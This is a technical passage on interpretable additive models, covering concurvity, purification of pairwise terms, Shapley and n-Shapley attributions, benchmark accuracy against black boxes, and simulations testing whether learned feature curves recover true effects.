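Real data contain only some combinations of feature values, so two models can agree on all the data while their curves differ by much more than a constant. If $x_1 = x_2$ in every row, then

$$3x_1 = a\,x_1 + (3-a)\,x_2$$

for every number $a$. When both features equal 0.5, the contributions are 1.5 and 0 for $a=3$, but 5 and −3.5 for $a=10$. Centring cannot choose between these versions, because all of them are centred if the features average zero.

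This is an extreme case of concurvity. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, define it as the existence of functions $h_1, \dots, h_d$ such that

$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j).$$

For any number $\Delta$, it is then possible to add $\Delta h_i$ to the curve of feature $i$ and subtract $\Delta h_j$ from the curve of every other feature:

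$$\sum_j c_j(x_j) \approx \bigl[c_i(x_i) + \Delta h_i(x_i)\bigr] + \sum_{j\neq i}\bigl[c_j(x_j) - \Delta h_j(x_j)\bigr].$$

The predictions barely change, however large the changes to the individual curves.

Concurvity can occur even when features are uncorrelated. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a standard normal feature $x_1$ and a second feature $x_2 = |x_1|$. Their correlation is zero, but the curve $|x_1|$ reproduces $x_2$ exactly. Concurvity can also involve several features at once, even when no two are copies of each other. If a soil sample's percentages of sand, silt and clay always sum to 100, adding 0.5 times each percentage to its curve raises the sum of the three contributions by exactly 50 for every sample. Lowering the baseline by 50 then leaves every prediction unchanged.

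Whether a dataset has concurvity also depends on how flexible the curves are. Take three patients aged 40, 55 and 70, with blood pressures of 120, 150 and 130. If the age curve gives them contributions of 1, 0 and 2, a blood-pressure curve that equals 1 at 120, 0 at 150 and 2 at 130 gives them the same contributions. With no limit on the curves, such a match exists for any table in which neither feature repeats a value. Siems and colleagues therefore define concurvity relative to a class of allowed functions. Neural networks allow a very large class, so Zhang, Martinelli and John expect concurvity to be worse with them than in classical GAMs.

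### Remedies for concurvity

If features are correlated but not copies of each other, more data can help separate their contributions. *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (2026) notes that under certain conditions on the data distribution, a centred additive function has only one set of curves even when the features are dependent. In practice, the estimates can still be poor. In a linear model with two features, a correlation of 0.95 makes each coefficient's standard error 3.2 times as large as it would be with uncorrelated features, and a correlation of 0.99 makes it 7.1 times as large.

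When features are exact copies of each other, more data do not determine how to divide the credit between them, so training has to choose a division. The output penalty in NAMs favours an even split. Siems and colleagues propose a penalty on correlations between contributions, which favours giving all the credit to one copy. Both penalties can produce repeatable curves without changing the predictions, and nothing in the data shows which is better. Zhang, Martinelli and John suggest giving domain experts several equally accurate solutions instead of one.

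Some quantities don't depend on the rule. For two copies, the sum of their contributions is always $3x_1$, so one could report a single number for the pair. For the soil sample, the difference between any two slopes is fixed, because adding 0.5 to every slope leaves it unchanged. The clay slope minus the sand slope, for example, gives the effect of replacing one percentage point of sand with clay. The effect of adding sand while holding silt and clay constant does depend on the rule, but no real sample could change that way.

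### Moving effects into interactions

Models with terms for pairs of features have another ambiguity, because a pair term can include any function of either feature alone. *SCAN* (2026) gives the example

$$x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2 = -x_1 + x_2 + x_1(x_2+2).$$

The left side has a rising curve for $x_1$ and the right side a falling one, although both sides are the same function. This function also equals $(x_1+1)(x_2+1) - 1$, which has no single-feature curves. The curves are therefore not uniquely determined, even when the data contain every combination of values.

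The functional ANOVA decomposition removes it by requiring each pair term to average zero along every row and column, so that the single-feature curves account for as much as possible. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability, their product splits in the same way as for the evenly spread features in the previous section:

$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\bigl(x_1-\tfrac12\bigr) + \tfrac12\bigl(x_2-\tfrac12\bigr) + \bigl(x_1-\tfrac12\bigr)\bigl(x_2-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

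At the input (1, 1), the baseline, the two features and the pair each supply one quarter of the output.

Lengerich and colleagues call the conversion to this form purification. Their method works on any model whose pair terms are tables, such as those built from trees:

1. Calculate the weighted average of each row of the table. Subtract it from the row and add it to the row feature's curve.
2. Do the same for each column and the column feature's curve.
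3. Repeat until every row and column averages zero.
4. Centre the curves and move their averages to the baseline.

For the product of two 0-or-1 features, the table starts with 0 and 0 in the row for $x_1=0$, and 0 and 1 in the row for $x_1=1$. The row averages are 0 and ½. Subtracting them leaves 0 and 0 in the first row, and −½ and ½ in the second. The column averages are now −¼ and ¼. Subtracting these leaves ¼ where the two features are equal and −¼ where they differ, as in the formula above.

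One pass is enough when all cells have equal weight. With unequal weights, correcting the columns can disturb the rows, but Lengerich and colleagues found that a few passes usually suffice. The procedure still converges when features are strongly correlated, but their theorem that the remaining error at least halves with each step is false in that case. For example, with two yes-or-no features correlated at 0.8, a step can leave 80% of the error.

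Purification can change what a reader would conclude from a trained model. In one model of Californian house prices, the unpurified table for latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. After purification, it no longer did. Fitting the single-feature curves first, as a GA²M does, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In a GA²M that predicted deaths in intensive care, purification still substantially changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function.

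### The choice of weights

The purified terms depend on how much weight each combination of values gets. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each equals 1 with probability $p$, purifying their product gives the following terms at the input (1, 1):

| $p$ | Baseline | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

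Every row has the same function, the same input and the same output of 1. When ones are rare, two together are unusual and the pair is credited with most of the output, whereas when ones are common, the baseline already accounts for most of it. Lengerich and colleagues regard the true data distribution as the right source of weights but acknowledge that it is hard to estimate from limited data.

When features are correlated, we have to choose between two kinds of weights. The first multiplies the features' separate distributions, as if they were independent. *SCAN* does this after training, and *Bayesian Neural Networks for Functional ANOVA model* (2025) uses the same kind of condition. The second uses the joint distribution, which gives little weight to rare combinations of feature values. This is harder to calculate because, as *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead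 Images* (2026) notes, there is no closed formula for dependent features.

The choice of weights can change the contributions a great deal. Let $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9, and consider the input (2, 2), where the output is 4. If the weights treat the features as independent, both features' curves are flat and the pair contributes all 4. If they follow the joint distribution, the baseline is 0.9, each feature contributes 1.49 and the pair contributes 0.12.

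The first version shows how the formula behaves over all combinations of feature values, including ones that almost never occur. The curves in the second version contain whatever single features can predict in realistic data. Each version is the unique answer for its weights, so a plot of purified curves needs a label giving the weights used.

### When contributions equal Shapley values

For a separable model, the centred contributions are also the Shapley values, provided that absent features are averaged over the reference data without regard to the known ones. The proof takes two steps. First, let $v(S)$ be the model's average output on the link scale when only the features in $S$ are known:

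$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j\in S} c_j(x_j) + \sum_{j\notin S}\mathbb{E}[c_j(X_j)].$$

Here $X_j$ is the value of feature $j$ in a randomly chosen case. Adding feature $i$ to the known features replaces its average contribution with its actual one and leaves every other term alone:

$$v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S) = c_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[c_i(X_i)].$$

The right side is the same for every $S$. Feature $i$ therefore gets the same credit in every order, and averaging over the orders gives

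$$\phi_i = c_i(x_i) - \mathbb{E}[c_i(X_i)].$$

The proof doesn't assume that the features are independent, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are correlated. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) proved a more general version in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*. They also checked the result on a GAM trained on US census data, using Kernel SHAP, a standard program that estimates Shapley values. The Kernel SHAP scores for one feature lay almost exactly on that feature's curve.

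The equality follows from algebra, so agreement between the Shapley values and the model's contributions is not evidence that the contributions are right. If $x_1 = x_2$ in the data, both features average zero, and the trained model is $10x_1 - 7x_2$, the Shapley values are $10x_1$ and $-7x_2$, which reproduce the arbitrary split caused by concurvity.

The equality also holds only on the link scale. A predicted class can involve an interaction even when the log-odds do not, as with the additive classifier for logical AND in the previous section. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) show that Shapley values for a numerical output can be computed in polynomial time when each feature has a small, fixed set of values, but that computing them for the predicted class is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. The predicted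 class is harder because a feature's effect on it depends on how many combinations of the other features put the total close enough to the threshold for that feature to change the class.

### Filling in absent features from the known ones

The equality fails if the value of each absent feature is predicted from the known ones. Take $f = x_1 + x_2$, where both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. Knowing $x_1$ now also gives an expected value for $x_2$, namely $\rho x_1$. The outputs for the four sets of known features are

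$$v(\emptyset)=0,\quad v(\{1\})=(1+\rho)x_1,\quad v(\{2\})=(1+\rho)x_2,\quad v(\{1,2\})=x_1+x_2.$$

If $x_1$ comes first, it gets $(1+\rho)x_1$. If it comes second, it gets $x_1 + x_2 - (1+\rho)x_2 = x_1 - \rho x_2$. The average is

$$\phi_1 = \Bigl(1+\frac{\rho}{2}\Bigr)x_1 - \frac{\rho}{2}\,x_2.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, the first feature's score is $1.4x_1 - 0.4x_2$, as in the previous section. At the input (1, 0), the two features score 1.4 and −0.4, while their centred contributions are 1 and 0. The second feature's score is negative because its value of 0 is lower than the 0.8 predicted from $x_1$.

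This method can assign a nonzero score to a feature that the model ignores. For $f = x_1$ with the same features, the score of $x_2$ is $\frac{\rho}{2}x_2$, because knowing $x_2$ helps predict $x_1$. The scores therefore reflect both how the model uses each feature and how much information that feature carries about the output.

On the other hand, these conditional Shapley values don't depend on how the model behaves for feature combinations that never occur. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are exact copies with mean zero, each gets $1.5x_1$ whether the model is $3x_1$ or $10x_1 - 7x_2$. Either copy is enough to determine the output, so the two share the credit equally. The attributions are unique despite concurvity, but they can't show that the first model ignores $x_2$ while the second uses it heavily.

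Enouen and Liu train additive models to produce conditional Shapley values directly. During training, they hide random sets of features and use only the terms whose features are all visible. The terms have to predict the expected output given those visible features. For $x_1 + x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8, the exact solution is

$$1.8x_1 + 1.8x_2 - 0.8(x_1+x_2).$$

The last part is a pair term, which the model uses only when both features are visible. Dividing it equally between the two features gives the Shapley values above. The training method determines the split between single-feature and pair terms, but in doing so adds a pair term to a function that doesn't need one.

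### n-Shapley values

If a model has interactions, Shapley values merge them into the scores of single features. Bordt and von Luxburg's n-Shapley values separate them again by also giving scores to groups of up to $n$ features. Ordinary Shapley values are the case $n=1$. For $n=2$, each pair gets the score

$$\Delta_{ij} = \sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}} \frac{|T|!\,(d-|T|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\}) - v(T\cup\{i\}) - v(T\cup\{j\}) + v(T)\bigr].$$

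The bracket is the effect of adding both features minus the sum of their separate effects. It is zero for every pair in a separable model, if absent features are averaged without regard to the known ones. To keep the total unchanged, each feature's score falls by half of every pair score that includes it:

$$\Phi_i = \phi_i - \tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\Delta_{ij}.$$

For larger $n$, the method adds scores for larger groups and corrects the scores for smaller groups in a similar way. The correction factors are the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that begins 1, −½, ⅙.

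In the previous section's example, $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1), each feature's Shapley value was 2. For $n=2$, the pair's score is 2, so each feature's own score falls to 1, and the three scores equal the three terms of the formula.

Bordt and von Luxburg prove more generally that if a model has no interactions among more than $n$ features, its n-Shapley values are the terms of an additive representation of the model. This again requires averaging over the absent features without conditioning on the known ones, unless all the features are independent.

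If $n$ is too small, the scores can suggest effects that the function doesn't have. Let three independent features each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and take their product at the input (1, 1, 1), where the output is 1:

| $n$ | Each feature | Each pair | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | no score | no score |
| 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 | no score |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scores in each row add up to 1, but only the last row shows that the function is a pure three-way interaction. At $n=2$, every feature has a negative score and every pair has a positive one, although the function has no single-feature or pairwise effects.

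Setting $n$ to the total number of features always gives a complete decomposition. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that every way of splitting a function into such terms corresponds to exactly one rule for $v(S)$, the output when only the features in $S$ are known. Choosing how to separate single-feature effects from interactions therefore amounts to choosing how to treat absent features.

A complete decomposition takes a lot of computation and is hard to read. With ten features it has 1,023 scores besides the baseline, and calculating them exactly requires $v(S)$ for all 1,024 sets of features. Each $v(S)$ is an average that must be estimated from data. Bordt and von Luxburg tested the estimates on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single high-order interaction. With up to a million samples per average, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect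 a seven-way interaction, but measuring it precisely would have taken far too many samples. When they used too few samples, the estimates included interactions among smaller groups of features that were not in the function.

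## Benchmarks: how much accuracy additivity costs

On tabular data, a model limited to one curve per feature can be as accurate as any black box or have several times the error. The difference depends on how much the features interact and how well the curves were fitted, and benchmark scores don't separate these two causes.

### Six datasets, four kinds of model

Xiong and colleagues compared their Neural Additive Experts with 13 other models on six datasets. Housing covers prices in 20,640 Californian census blocks, and Year covers the release years of 515,345 songs, described by 90 audio features. The other four are yes-or-no tasks: two based on intensive-care records (MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III), one on whether income exceeds $50,000, and one on credit-card fraud. They retrained the NAM with newer code, so their NAM scores are a better guide than those Agarwal and colleagues published in 2020.

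The table shows ten of the models. The Housing column gives the root-mean-square error in units of $100,000, and the Year column gives the mean squared error, so lower is better for both. The other columns give the AUC, the chance that the model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The last row gives the smallest and largest spread in scores between repeated runs among the ten models.

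| Model | Housing | MIMIC-II | MIMIC-III | Income | Credit | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Separable* | | | | | | |
| Linear | 0.735 | 0.796 | 0.772 | 0.900 | 0.976 | 88.89 |
| NAM | 0.572 | 0.834 | 0.813 | 0.910 | 0.977 | 85.25 |
| EBM | 0.559 | 0.835 | 0.809 | 0.927 | 0.974 | 85.81 |
| NODE-GAM | 0.558 | 0.832 | 0.814 | 0.927 | 0.981 | 85.09 |
| *With pairwise terms* | | | | | | |
| EB²M (EBM with pairs) | 0.492 | 0.848 | 0.821 | 0.928 | 0.982 | 83.16 |
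| NB²M (neural basis model with pairs) | 0.478 | 0.848 | 0.819 | 0.917 | 0.978 | 79.01 |
| *Context-dependent* | | | | | | |
| Neural Additive Experts | 0.451 | 0.847 | 0.825 | 0.927 | 0.982 | 78.66 |
| *Black boxes* | | | | | | |
| Fully connected network | 0.501 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.914 | 0.981 | 78.48 |
| NODE (soft decision trees) | 0.523 | 0.843 | 0.828 | 0.919 | 0.981 | 76.21 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.443 | 0.844 | 0.819 | 0.928 | 0.978 | 78.53 |
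| *Spreads, smallest to largest* | 0.000–0.006 | 0.011–0.014 | 0.003–0.010 | 0.002–0.003 | 0.006–0.015 | 0.01–0.56 |

Separability reduces accuracy most clearly on Housing, where the NAM's typical error is about $57,000 and XGBoost's is about $44,000. NB²M closes 73% of this gap and Neural Additive Experts close 94%. On Year, the best separable model's typical error is 9.2 years and NODE's is 8.7. This gap is also far larger than the spreads, but it is only half a year.

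The spreads for these two datasets come from ten random seeds on one fixed train-test split, so they don't include the variation from which census blocks landed in the test set. That variation could easily matter for the 0.008 gap between Neural Additive Experts and XGBoost, but hardly for the 0.094 gap between the NAM and NB²M.

For the other four datasets, the spreads come from five different divisions of the data, and most gaps are no larger than the spreads:

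- On Income, the EBM trails XGBoost by 0.001, with a spread of 0.003. The NAM trails the EBM by 0.017, although both are separable, so the method of fitting the curves matters much more here than additivity.
- On Credit, only 492 of 284,807 transactions are fraudulent, which leaves about 98 per test set. The scores of all the models lie too close together to rank them.
- On MIMIC-II, pairwise terms add 0.013 to the best separable score, about the size of one spread.
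- On MIMIC-III, NODE beats the best separable model by 0.014, twice its own spread of 0.007.

All the models were evaluated on the same five divisions of the data, so the spread of the differences between models would be a more sensitive test. Xiong and colleagues report only the spread for each model separately.

They were also testing their own method, and they tuned it on each dataset. Its Housing error ranged from 0.447 to 0.479 depending on the number of experts, and at 0.479 it would have done no better than NB²M.

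### Latitude and longitude

Much of the gap on Housing probably comes from location. An additive model has one curve for latitude and one for longitude, so it can raise predicted prices across a whole band of the map but not in a single city alone.

Four cities in southern California form a rough rectangle. Los Angeles and San Bernardino lie at about the same latitude, with Palmdale and Victorville half a degree further north. Los Angeles and Palmdale share a longitude, as do San Bernardino and Victorville. In a separable model, the location effects must therefore satisfy

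$$\text{Los Angeles} + \text{Victorville} = \text{San Bernardino} + \text{Palmdale}.$$

Suppose that otherwise identical homes cost $100,000 more in Los Angeles than in the other three cities. With equal numbers of homes in each city, the best additive fit is:

| City | True premium | Best additive fit |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | $100,000 | $75,000 |
| San Bernardino | 0 | $25,000 |
| Palmdale | 0 | $25,000 |
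| Victorville | 0 | −$25,000 |

The prediction for every city is off by $25,000, and more data or larger subnetworks would not help. A single pairwise term for latitude and longitude would remove the error. The experiment doesn't include a model with only that term added, so it doesn't show how much of the real gap is due to location. Other interactions also contribute. Xiong and colleagues found that the effect of the average number of rooms varies from place to place around Los Angeles.

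Varying the penalty on disagreement among experts gives a cleaner estimate of the total accuracy lost to additivity, because it changes how additive the model is without changing the architecture. The error was 0.451 at the default penalty, 0.458 at ten times that penalty and 0.515 at a hundred times. At a thousand times, the model was fully separable and the error was 0.582, 29% higher than at the default. This slightly overstates the loss, since an ordinary NAM had an error of 0.572.

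None of these errors shows whether the contributions are right, because they depend only on the total.

### Why classifiers seem to lose less

The additive model clearly loses accuracy on two datasets, both regression tasks. The four datasets with little or no measured loss are all classification tasks scored by AUC, which may hide some of the loss because it depends only on how a model ranks the cases. For example, the additive classifier for logical AND in the theory section gave totals of 1, −1, −1 and −3. The one positive case ranks first, so the AUC is a perfect 1 even though the target contains an interaction. A pure interaction such as XOR would still lower the AUC.

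Thielmann and colleagues found the same pattern when they tested NAMformer, which combines single-feature curves with a transformer. On four classification datasets, a classical GAM's AUC was 0.002 to 0.022 lower than XGBoost's. On California house prices, the GAM's squared error was 81% higher than XGBoost's (0.288 compared with 0.159).

How much the lost accuracy matters therefore depends on how people use the output. A hospital that only wants to call the 100 patients at highest risk needs a good ranking, but one that tells each patient their risk needs accurate probabilities. An additive model with an excellent AUC can still get those probabilities wrong for particular combinations of features.

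### Poorly fitted curves

A separable model can score badly for reasons other than interactions in the data. On one regression dataset, Thielmann and colleagues reported squared errors of 0.580 for a linear model, 0.557 for a GAM, 0.927 for a NAM and 0.108 for NAMformer. A NAM can represent any linear model, so its higher error must come from poor training or poor settings, even though Thielmann and colleagues tuned every model. Comparing NAMformer with the NAM would therefore greatly exaggerate how much accuracy is lost by requiring additivity. The GAM gives a fairer estimate, and its error is still five times NAMformer's.

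An EBM reported as separable may also contain pairwise terms, because the standard software adds them unless the user turns them off. Thielmann and colleagues report almost identical errors for the EBM and its pairwise version on nearly every dataset. On house prices, the squared error of their supposedly separable EBM is 1.23 times XGBoost's. Xiong and colleagues found a ratio of 1.59 for the separable EBM and 1.23 for the pairwise one. The EBM of Thielmann and colleagues therefore probably had pairwise terms too, in which case we can learn little about separable models from its good scores.

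Thielmann and colleagues conclude that NAMformer can match the performance of black boxes. It did about as well as the plain transformer when both had identical settings, but after the two were tuned separately, NAMformer's squared error was about 30% higher on two of four regression datasets. Both comparisons test whether adding the curves to a transformer makes it less accurate. They don't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring additivity, because NAMformer also contains an unrestricted transformer term.

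### Comparisons across hundreds of datasets

The broadest independent evidence is *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025), a systematic review of 143 papers that tested both kinds of model on a total of 430 datasets. According to the reviewed papers, the neural network was better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM was better on 19%, and the two were equivalent on 9%. The verdict was unclear for the rest. Doohan and colleagues also compared the reported scores directly and found no consistent winner, though networks tended to do better on datasets with more cases and more features.

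Most of these networks were weak by current standards. Where papers reported the number of hidden layers, 70% of the networks had only one. The median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven features. The literature search ended in November 2024. The review is good evidence that a GAM is a reasonable choice for the small datasets common in ecology or engineering, but it doesn't show how GAMs compare with today's best models.

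The most useful source for that is the evaluation of TICL³, the method that fits a new linear rule for each case. Eisenberg and colleagues compared it with an EBM, a NAM and TabICLv2, a recent tabular foundation model. They used four collections of classification datasets, 386 in total with some possible overlap, and 119 regression datasets. The table shows average accuracy over the 386 classification datasets, weighted equally. The regression error is the root-mean-square error divided by the standard deviation of the outcome, so always predicting the average would score about 1.

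| Model | Classification accuracy | Regression error |
|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 84.5% | 0.479 |
| TICL³ (context-dependent) | 83.4% | 0.515 |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 82.1% | 0.537 |
| EBM | 81.0% | 0.601 |
| NAM | 80.0% | not tested |
| Logistic or ridge regression | 76.0% | 0.702 |

The EBM is 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model TabICLv2. But CatBoost, which can use any interaction, is also 2.4 points less accurate than TabICLv2, so most of the EBM's deficit may come from TabICLv2's pretraining rather than from additivity. In regression, the EBM's error is 12% higher than CatBoost's and 25% higher than TabICLv2's.

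Several features of the experiment could bias these gaps. Eisenberg and colleagues used at most 1,600 training cases per classification dataset, and interactions are hard to learn from so few. With more data, the black boxes' advantage might grow. If the EBM had its default pairwise terms, a strictly separable version would probably have done worse. Eisenberg and colleagues had no stake in whether the EBM or TabICLv2 did better, but a weak EBM makes TICL³ look good.

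Pairwise terms seem to recover much of the loss. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested a GAM with smooth curves and a term for every pair of features on 300 datasets. Without any tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in classification. They also report, without giving figures, that a version without the pairwise terms did worse on the datasets where they tried it.

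### Predicting in regions without training data

Ordinary benchmarks draw the training and test cases from the same population. Dimitriadis and colleagues also tested how well their model predicts cases that fall in gaps in the training data. For each dataset, they used a search algorithm to look for a region of feature values that was hard to predict from the rest. They then removed that region from the training data and used it as the test set.

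In this harder test, the additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM, a boosted-tree program, on 18 of 22 regression datasets. Accuracy here is $R^2$, the share of the outcome's variance that a model explains. The additive model's average advantage was 0.247, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.048 to 0.488, but most of it came from two datasets. The median advantage was 0.12.

This suggests that a restricted model can be the safer choice for unfamiliar cases, though additivity may not be the reason. The additive model's curves are smooth, while trees predict in steps, and that difference alone could explain the result. The search may also have put LightGBM at a disadvantage, because for most datasets it targeted regions where averaging the nearest training cases fails, and trees also predict by averaging groups of similar cases.

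### From table columns to pixels

The loss in accuracy also depends on what the features are. Kishimoto and colleagues compared additive models with black boxes on six classification datasets that have 561 to 5,000 features. The table shows percentage accuracy on four of them. The pairwise model is their selective NAM with 500 single-feature and 500 pair subnetworks.

| Dataset | Logistic regression | NAM | NAM with pairs | Fully connected network | XGBoost |
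|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity from phone sensors | 98.2 | 98.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.1 |
| Epsilon | 89.9 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 88.4 |
| Guillermo | 72.0 | 77.1 | 80.1 | 77.4 | 82.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 84.7 | 86.3 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 89.8 |

On the phone-sensor data, even logistic regression comes within a point of the best model. The dataset's 561 features are summaries that engineers computed from the raw signals, and they may already include some of the useful combinations. On Epsilon, logistic regression is the most accurate model.

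Fashion-MNIST consists of small grey pictures of clothes, and each feature is the brightness of one pixel. The NAM misclassifies 13.7% of the pictures and the fully connected network 9.0%. The NAM does this well only because the pictures all have the same layout, so a given pixel usually shows the same part of a garment. In ordinary photographs, the same pixel might show a sleeve in one picture and a wall in the next, but a separable model would have to use the same curve for both. Words in a sentence raise a similar problem, as "not good" showed, so the small losses on tables don't show how much accuracy a separable model would lose on images or text.

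## Simulations: whether the learned functions recover a known truth

Accuracy depends only on the sum of the curves, so a model can predict well even when the individual curves are wrong. Checking a curve requires knowing the true effect, which real data don't contain. A hospital records whether a patient died, but not how much the patient's blood pressure added to the risk. In a simulation, researchers choose the effects, generate outcomes from them, and compare the learned curves with the true effects.

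### Different curves at the same accuracy

Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, fitted several kinds of GAM to data on 6,172 defendants in Florida to predict who would reoffend. These models included an EBM and a sparse variant that adds each new tree to the most useful feature instead of cycling through them all. The researchers also fitted smooth spline curves and a fused lasso additive model (FLAM), which penalises changes between neighbouring values and so produces flat curves with few steps.

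The four models had AUCs between 0.742 and 0.745, a smaller difference than the spread of about 0.015 between runs, but their curves differed. The spline model showed a strong effect of race, while the sparse EBM showed almost none. The spline curve for length of stay rose steeply, while FLAM's was flat. The sparse EBM's predictions may still differ by race despite its flat curve, because correlated features can carry the same information.

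Chang and colleagues use the term "data fidelity" for how well a GAM reflects the true patterns in the data. For real data, they estimate it by training five models on random halves of the training set and measuring the loss of their average prediction. Averaging removes much of the variation between the models, so the remaining loss is mostly error the models share plus unpredictable noise. But the estimate depends only on predictions, so if $x_1 = x_2$ in the data, $3x_1$ and $10x_1 - 7x_2$ would get the same score.

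### Real features with simulated outcomes

For a direct test, Chang and colleagues kept the features of six real datasets and replaced the outcomes:

1. Train a GAM on the real data and treat its curves as the truth.
2. Generate new outcomes from that GAM.
3. Train each kind of GAM on the new outcomes.
4. Measure the average absolute difference between the learned and true curves.

They repeated this using five kinds of GAM to generate the true curves. A method generally did best when the curves came from a model of its own kind. On the intensive-care data, splines recovered a smooth blood-pressure curve well and a stepped one badly, and FLAM did the opposite.

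The tree-based models produced abrupt changes near 175 and 225 even when the true blood-pressure curve was smooth. On the real data, the EBM's risk curve dipped suddenly near 175, 200 and 225, and Chang and colleagues think this is because doctors treat patients more aggressively above these thresholds. The explanation may be right, but an abrupt change in a tree-based curve is weak evidence for it.

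For each source of truth, Chang and colleagues gave the worst method 0 and the best 100, then took each method's lowest score over the five sources. The averages over the datasets were 54 for FLAM, 52 for one-feature XGBoost trees, 38 for EBMs, 35 for splines and 20 for logistic regression. These scores are relative, so they don't show how far any curve was from the truth. Chang and colleagues recommend tree-based GAMs, including EBMs, partly for their fidelity, but in this test EBMs barely beat splines, and FLAM, which doesn't use trees, came first.

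Chang and colleagues did not include NAMs. More recently, *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compared four ways of fitting additive models, some neural and one that produces step functions. The four methods produced curves that agreed closely where data were dense and differed mainly at the extremes. Some of the disagreement that Chang and colleagues found may therefore come from methods designed to favour sparse or flat curves.

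### Seven related features

Zhang, Martinelli and John tested NAMs on a simulation in which several features carry nearly the same information. The features $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The others depend on them:

$$x_4 = x_2^3 + x_3^2 + e_4,\quad x_5 = x_3^2 + e_5,\quad x_6 = x_2^2 + x_4^2 + e_6,\quad x_7 = x_1x_2 + e_7.$$

Each $e$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The outcome is

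$$y = 2x_1^2 + x_5^3 + 2\sin(x_6) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 0.5. Only $x_1$, $x_5$ and $x_6$ affect $y$ directly. Zhang and colleagues trained NAMs on three sets of features, with five random seeds each:

| Features given to the NAM | Test error | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.521 | 0.010 |
| $x_1, x_5, x_6$ (the true set) | 0.528 | 0.012 |
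| $x_1, x_3, x_6$ | 0.539 | 0.009 |

Replacing $x_5$ with $x_3$ raises the error by only about one standard deviation. Because $x_5$ is almost exactly $x_3^2$, the curve $x_3^6$ can stand in for $x_5^3$. Even with perfect training and unlimited data, the errors would be 0.500 for the true set and about 0.503 for the set with $x_3$ instead.

One model correctly predicts that changing $x_5$ while holding $x_3$ fixed would change the outcome, while the other predicts no change because it does not use $x_5$. But Zhang and colleagues chose the features for each model, so this experiment does not show how a NAM would divide credit among the features if it had all seven.

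### A penalty on correlated contributions

Siems and colleagues ran the same simulation with all seven features, as a test of their penalty for reducing concurvity. They add $\lambda R$ to the training loss, where

$$R = \frac{2}{d(d-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl|\operatorname{Corr}\bigl(c_i(x_i),\,c_j(x_j)\bigr)\bigr|.$$

This is the average absolute correlation between the contributions of each pair of features, calculated on each training batch. It is 0 if no two contributions are correlated and 1 if all are perfectly correlated. The penalty discourages large contributions that cancel each other, such as $10x_1$ and $-7x_2$ for two copies of a feature.

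The first test of the penalty used a simpler problem, with $y = x_1$ and an irrelevant second feature. When the features were independent, NAMs recovered the truth with or without the penalty. When the features were identical, unpenalised NAMs used both, while penalised ones mostly relied on one, which was arbitrary. At a correlation of 0.9, penalised NAMs relied on $x_1$ more often than $x_2$, but not always.

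The penalty works well in a time-series example with a daily and a weekly cycle. The model represents each cycle as a sum of waves. The seventh wave of the weekly cycle repeats exactly once a day, so the model can move parts of the daily pattern into the weekly one. Without the penalty, the two components contained rapid oscillations that cancelled each other out. Adding the penalty clearly separated the daily and weekly patterns, with little loss of accuracy.

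The results for the seven-feature simulation are less clear. The table compares each feature's importance in the best-fitting of 20 runs with the value implied by the true formula, both divided by the importance of $x_1$. Importance is the average absolute size of a feature's centred contribution. The last column shows results with a standard L1 penalty, which pushes weak contributions towards zero.

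| | Truth | No penalty | Concurvity penalty | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_6$ | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| $x_5$ | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| $x_2$ | 0 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| $x_7$ | 0 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| *Average variance explained* | | 80.8% | 79.3% | 79.1% |
| *Average concurvity $R$* | | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

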